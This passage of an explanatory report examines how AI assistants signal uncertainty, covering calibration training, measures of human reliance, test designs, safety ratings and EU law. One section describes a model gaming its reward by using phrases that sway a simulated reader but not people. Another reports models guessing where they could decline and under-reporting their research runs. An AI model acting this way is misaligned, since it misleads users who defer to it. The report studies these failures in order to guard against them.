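The training also changed the model's tone. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered correctly with 100% confidence and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this off-putting. The tone could also do harm, because an authoritative tone that helps people accept right answers will also make them more likely to accept a wrong one if the model misjudges what it knows.

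### Real readers and simulated ones

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), visitors to a research website read short texts and judged whether a person or an AI had written them. Each text came with hints from a language model about what to look for, but no verdict. The researchers used 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people to train a simulator that predicted how people would respond to a given text and set of hints. They then trained the open model Qwen 3.6 to write hints that, according to the simulator, would lead people to the right decision.

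In the final experiment, 1,277 other people saw either a text alone or a text with one kind of hint.

| What people saw | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 50.2% |
| Hints from the untrained model | 51.2% |
| Hints trained on a language model's simulated decisions | 55.2% |
| Hints trained on human decisions | 63.8% |

Training on 18,891 human judgements of which hints were better was no more effective than training on simulated decisions. This supports the worry about preference ratings, since people evidently preferred hints that didn't help them decide. In a second task, guessing a US politician's party from a speech, hints from a model trained on human decisions raised accuracy from 50.7% with the speech alone to 61.7%.

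The simulated decisions were a poor substitute because the language model making them was too good at the task. With the original hints, it was right 76.4% of the time, while people were right 51.3% of the time. A reader who already knows the answer doesn't need a good explanation, so training on that reader's decisions does little to reward the model for writing one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had run into the same problem, so they blanked out the answers.

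However, the hints didn't signal the model's limits. After the training, hints for AI-written texts pointed to signs of AI writing 81% of the time, compared with less than 40% for every other method, so they helped people mainly by steering them towards the right verdict. If the model misjudged a text, its hints would steer people towards the wrong verdict. The experiment measured overall accuracy, which can rise even if people do worse when the model is wrong.

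### How a model could game its listener

A model can't earn the reward in these methods through persuasion alone, because the reward depends on the truth as well as on the reader's response. It could if developers rewarded only acceptance, for example by training on users' approval of unchecked answers. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) rewards explanations that convince a second model of the correct choice, which works only where the developer knows that choice.

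A model can still exploit differences between a simulated reader and a real one. For example, it might learn to use a phrase that makes the simulator discount an answer but that people ignore. The reward would then rise while real users went on accepting errors. Band and colleagues and Shu and colleagues both limited this by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier style. The risk remains, since Shu's simulator picked the more helpful of two sets of hints only 64% of the time, or 72% when the difference was large. Both teams tested the trained model on people rather than relying on the simulator for their final results.

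Another weakness is that none of these readers could look anything up. Training doesn't reward a signal that sends someone to a pharmacist if the reader has no pharmacist to ask. Stengel-Eskin's scoring treats rejecting a wrong answer as equal to accepting a right one, but a person who rejects a wrong answer and has no other source still doesn't know what to do.

### What developers ask of their models

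The two best-known public specifications for model behavior give general guidance on expressing confidence honestly. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where it matters, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI also asks its models to express uncertainty in its Model Spec, where it has ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

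OpenAI's specification ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The usual 1-or-0 scoring gives the last three the same score. Correctness minus the Brier loss keeps the whole order. If "confident" means 100%, "hedged" means 50%, and no answer counts as 0, the scores are 1, 0.75, 0, −0.25 and −1. A developer could therefore turn this ranking into a reward with little change, at least for questions that have a known answer.

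The evidence that models meet these standards is mixed. Claude Fable 5.1 often guesses when it could decline. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 disclosed little about the repeated runs behind their research results, though Claude Fable 5 appears to summarise coding work far more honestly than an older model did. We can't tell from these results how much the written specification contributed, because developers change the data, the rewards and the model at the same time.

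### A training recipe for people who defer

These methods could be combined into a single procedure for users who can't judge the answers themselves. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, but the combination is speculative.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Include many questions that the model lacks the evidence to answer | Tested on HotpotQA; broader coverage is conjectural |
| Fine-tune the model to state a wide range of confidence levels | Tested; it may cost accuracy on unfamiliar tasks |
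| Reward correctness minus the Brier loss, with equal weights | Tested on small models |
| State a threshold in the prompt and train the model to follow it | Tested; fails on obscure facts |
| Set the threshold to the accuracy of the user's next best option | Conjectural; follows from the derivation above |
| Teach raters not to mark down hedges on doubtful answers | Conjectural; Zhou and colleagues suggest it |
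| Train the wording on real people's decisions | Tested for hints, but not for hedges |
| Reward signals that send the user to a better source | Conjectural |

The last step would need readers who can check an answer elsewhere. The reward could be 1 if the reader ends up with the right answer, minus a small penalty *c* each time they check. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right and the other source's has probability *a*, a warning that makes the reader check changes the expected reward by *a* − *p* − *c*, so warning raises the reward exactly when checking is worth the reader's effort. A model that hedged everything would lose *c* on every needless check, so this reward would discourage constant hedging without a separate rule against it.

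Developers could collect these decisions as Shu and colleagues did, by adding a search button and recording when people use it. But most participants in that study made only a handful of decisions, too few to get used to a warning, so *c* would also have to account for how much each needless warning reduces the attention people give to later ones. No experiment has yet measured this effect in chatbot users.

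## How can limit signals be tested?

A developer can measure a new model's calibration within hours by running it on questions with known answers. Testing whether its signals protect anyone takes longer and costs more because it requires human participants. Calibration is still worth measuring, since no wording can help users if the model's confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But a good calibration score doesn't show what users ask, how they interpret the reply or what they do next.

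In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that a lot can go wrong at those stages. They gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

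| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using those models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group was better than the model users at naming relevant conditions and about as good at choosing what to do. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete. Participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion from those the model made. A confidence figure beside each condition might have helped them choose. But a model that is well calibrated on complete scenarios may be badly calibrated on the partial descriptions people type.

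The study measured accuracy, not calibration, and it tested models from 2024, so newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details. It is still good evidence that testing a model alone can mislead. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the study.

In order of cost, a developer can run four kinds of test:

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
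|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Calibration, discrimination and missed errors, topic by topic | What people do with the signal |
| Simulated users | Which wordings are worth testing on people | The size of the effect on people |
| People in controlled tasks | Whether the signal changes which answers they follow | Whether the effect lasts |
| Live use | Effects on habits, with real stakes | Which answers were wrong, unless someone audits them |

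### What to count

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of answers that people follow. Suppose two groups each see 100 answers, 80 of which are right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong answers followed | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |

Group B follows four times as many wrong answers. If a signal moved people from Group B's behaviour to Group A's, a study that reported only agreement would find no effect. Measuring agreement separately for the system's right and wrong answers gives the rates of underreliance and overreliance. Raees and Papangelis excluded experiments from their review if they measured nothing more informative than agreement, switching or accuracy. Of the 22 experiments they kept, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance.

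Agreement also includes people who would have given the same answer alone and so didn't rely on the system at all. To exclude them, researchers can ask for a person's own answer, show the advice and let the person switch, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. The share of people who switch is no more informative than agreement, because they may switch to a wrong answer. Two measures take correctness into account:

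- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people end up right when their first answer was wrong and the system was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people stay right when their first answer was right and the system was wrong.

For numerical answers, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first guess towards the advice. If someone guesses that a repair will cost £400, sees an estimate of £1,000 from the system and settles on £850, they have moved £450 of the £600 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.75. This doesn't measure whether moving was wise, so researchers should report it separately for good and bad advice.

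These measures suit people who have an answer of their own. Someone who has no idea whether two medicines interact will rarely give a correct first answer, which leaves few cases for measuring relative self-reliance. Asking for a first answer also changes behaviour, and was one of the designs that reduced overreliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. A test of deference should therefore show the system's answer straight away and use a separate group to measure how well people do without it.

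Researchers should record whether people check the AI's answers separately from whether they end up with the right answer. Someone who follows a wrong answer without looking anything up is deferring, but someone who looks it up and still gets it wrong may have found a bad source. A test can provide a search panel and log when people use it. If the signal is informative and people understand it, adding it should increase checking more for wrong answers than for right ones.

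### Scoring a phrase by what people do

In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) turned their game about capital cities into a general test of how a model expresses confidence. Participants still see only the opening words of a reply and choose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. A phrase's score is the share of times people rely on a reply that opens with it. Each person plays with several AI agents, so the researchers can compare how the same person reacts to the same phrase in different settings.

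In one experiment, 50 people answered the same 30 geography questions with two agents. The confident agent mixed phrases like "I'm certain it's" with moderate ones like "I'm pretty sure it's", while the unconfident agent mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57.4% when the unconfident one did. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, the same gap.) Even if both agents were perfectly calibrated, people would still treat the same words differently. Reliance also varied by subject, with people relying on doubtful phrases 14.6% of the time in college mathematics and 7.3% in law.

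These reliance rates show whether people are protected only when combined with how often each phrase accompanies a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and people rely on the answers with each phrase at about the rates in the experiment.

| Phrase | Right answers | Wrong answers | How often people rely on it | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 51 | 9 | 95% | 8.6 |
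| Moderate | 18 | 12 | 55% | 6.6 |
| Doubtful | 3 | 7 | 10% | 0.7 |

People would follow about 16 of the 28 wrong answers (57%) and 59 of the 72 right ones (81%). If the developer replaced the moderate phrases with doubtful ones, those shares would fall to 37% and 70%, provided people still interpreted each phrase the same way. The experiment with two agents suggests their interpretation might change, so the developer would have to test the new mix of phrases on people again.

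A phrase that works in the game may have less effect at the top of a long, fluent reply, because the game leaves out the answer and any explanation.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, extended the test to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with bilingual people playing in both English and their other language. When asked to state its confidence, GPT-4o expressed doubt in 59% of its Japanese answers but only about 4% of its English ones. However, the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, which cancelled the safety benefit of the extra hedging. A developer who tested only the English version would have missed this.

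### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Recruiting people for every new version of a chatbot is expensive, so some developers have another language model play the user. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried this with the Rel-A.I. questions. For college mathematics, they got these reliance rates:

| Phrase | People | Phi 3.5 mini | Qwen 72B | Mistral Small |
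|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90.1% | 94.8% | 55.2% | 43.2% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 94.8% | 48.8% | 35.0% |
| Doubtful | 14.6% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 13.5% |

*The figures for Phi come from sampled decisions and those for the other two models from the probabilities they gave to each choice.*

Phi relied on nearly everything, while the smaller Qwen 0.5B always looked the answer up. Mistral Small came closest of the four models whose probabilities the researchers measured, but it was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points across all subjects. Mistral Small and Qwen 72B ranked the combinations of subject and phrase in roughly the same order as people, but they predicted differences between subjects less accurately than a rule that assumed there were none.

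Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which phrase went with which question because the original study released only averages. None of the models tested were frontier models. Stronger models might do better, but general capability seems to be a poor guide to how closely a model imitates people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. The AI agent serving the customers completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were politer, volunteered more information and complained less. A prompt written to correct these differences in one simulator made it less like people overall.

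Averages can hide further problems. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users obscured differences in how well agents served different demographic groups. In Bean's study, simulated patients' success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to people's success in the same scenario. Combining simulators that behave differently can partly address these problems. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing and found that a complementary pair came closer to real users than either simulator did alone.

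Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare systems broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. A developer testing limit signals could use simulators to narrow 50 wordings down to five, if the simulators' ranking matches people's on a few wordings tested with both. But simulators can't show that a warning is strong enough, because they may respond to hedges that people ignore or, like Phi, be unaffected by hedges that people act on.

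### A test for people who defer

Many of the experiments on hedges used a system that was wrong about half the time, which gives people little reason to defer. A test for people who do defer could copy the Volvo experiments, in which the hazard appeared only after half an hour of faultless driving:

1. Recruit people who can't judge the answers, and confirm this by giving them similar questions without help.
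2. Have them use the assistant over several days for about 40 questions that it answers correctly, and confirm each result so that they learn to trust it.
3. Insert wrong answers that look like the right ones, with or without a signal.
4. Leave some wrong answers unmarked and mark some right ones, at the rates at which the real detector makes those mistakes.
5. Record whether people follow each answer, check it or set it aside, and correct every wrong answer at the end.

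Each group, or arm, gets a different version:

| Arm | What participants see | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | The answers, unmarked | How far people defer after a good run |
| Real signal | Marks where the system's own detector puts them | The effect of the signal as users would get it, compared with no signal |
| Shuffled signal | The same number of marks, placed at random | General caution, as opposed to use of the information in the marks |
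| Ideal signal | Marks on exactly the wrong answers | How much a better detector would add |
| Short history | The real signal after 5 right answers instead of 40 | How much a long good run weakens the signal |
| No assistant | The questions and a search panel | Whether people would do better without the system |

A trial can test how a signal affects people's responses to undetected failures without a separate arm, because these failures appear unmarked in both the no-signal and real-signal arms. If people follow them more often in the real-signal arm, the signal has probably led them to treat unmarked answers as safe. A signal could then help with the failures it marks and still do harm overall.

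The test must still include correct answers after the system starts to fail. If every later answer were wrong, a signal that warned every time would get a perfect score, and participants would soon distrust everything. Keeping failures rare means that each participant provides only a few useful judgements. Anyone who notices the first failure will be warier of the next, so researchers should analyse the first one separately.

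### How many people

For two arms with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ of following wrong answers, the number of independent judgements needed per arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constants give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its *power*) and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. In Kim's study, people who saw no hedges ended up with the AI's wrong answer 67% of the time. Detecting a fall from 67% to 50% requires an *n* of 7.84 × (0.221 + 0.25) / 0.0289, or about 128.

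Judgements by the same person are not independent, since some people are more trusting than others. If each person judges *m* wrong answers and the correlation between those judgements is *ρ*, the number of judgements needed must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With four wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1.6, so the arm needs about 205 judgements, or 52 people. If only each person's first wrong answer counts, it needs 128 people. Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. A fall from 67% to 60% would take nearly 300 per arm, even with four wrong answers each.

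Showing that a signal does no harm can take more people than showing that it helps. Suppose people follow 90% of right answers, and the developer wants to rule out a fall of 5 percentage points. If the signal causes no fall, this takes about 565 independent judgements per arm, or 136 people who each judge 20 right answers, with the same correlation between each person's judgements. A test with 52 people per arm could therefore show that the signal helps but easily miss a fall of this size.

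When a failure is so dangerous that even a low rate matters, the developer can test the model alone and count how often it fails to warn. If it warns in all of *n* trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is because a model with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing all *n* trials, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If a chatbot warns about all of 300 dangerous drug combinations, its failure rate is probably below 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble what users ask, and 300 rewordings of one question don't count as 300 trials.

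### Live use

Only live use can show whether people still heed a signal after months of using the same product. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance changes over time. A company could randomly assign users to different versions of a warning, then have experts audit a sample of the answers. If 2% of answers are wrong, the experts would have to audit about 6,400 answers per version to find 128 wrong ones, unless they concentrate on topics where errors are common. User satisfaction can't replace the audit, because deferring users often don't know that an answer was wrong.

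Developers can test limit signals in a live product by comparing two plausible warnings. This avoids planting false medical answers, which nobody should do in a live product, and withholding a warning known to work, which would be hard to justify. The logs must include what the user saw and when, the kind of record the NTSB wants Level 2 cars to keep of their alerts.

### Public safety ratings

Car buyers can consult independent ratings of driver assistance. In March 2024, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation systems. Of 14 systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The institute looks at whether the car monitors the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly its alerts escalate and what it does if the driver doesn't respond. It also checks whether the automation works with the seat belt unfastened or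 emergency braking switched off. How well the car steers doesn't affect the rating.

In 2020, Euro NCAP introduced assisted-driving grades that scored both how much help the car gave and how well it kept the driver engaged. A high score for help could not make up for a low one for engagement, so Tesla's Model 3 received only a "moderate" grade despite its very capable assistance. Euro NCAP also considered whether the maker oversold the system in its publicity and manual.

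Both schemes mainly rate whether the car keeps its driver attentive. A car could do well in them and still give no sign that it won't brake for a stopped vehicle. Tests can also miss the conditions where the danger lies, as when the Mach-E did well in braking tests that stopped far short of highway speeds. A rating for AI assistants would need to:

- test the finished product, including its interface, and repeat the test after major updates
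- use secret questions and replace them regularly, so that developers can't train on them
- include rare and difficult topics, and report the worst topic as well as the average
- use people who can't judge the answers, and report both the wrong answers they follow and the right ones they reject
- report how many errors the system fails to mark

Euro NCAP's rule would be worth copying, because people have more reason to stop checking an assistant when it is more accurate. A high score for accuracy should not make up for a poor score for signalling the assistant's limits.

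### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to state the limits of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

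These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) it postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
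|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover |

Many assistants will probably remain outside the high-risk rules even then. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and assessing credit. A general chatbot that someone asks about lithium and ibuprofen is unlikely to count as high-risk unless its maker intends it for a listed use or as a medical device. Makers of general-purpose models must describe their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them, but not to the person typing the question. Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, but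 it doesn't require them to show when they are likely to be wrong.

For the systems it covers, the Act requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible, which is weaker than requiring them to reduce it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty will be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments support the concern. In Volvo's, more than a quarter of drivers hit an object even though they had learned that the car would not brake for one.

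A regulator could test a signal by comparing how many wrong answers people follow, and how many right ones they reject, with and without it. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems that meet harmonised European standards are presumed to comply, so those standards would be a natural place for such a test. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
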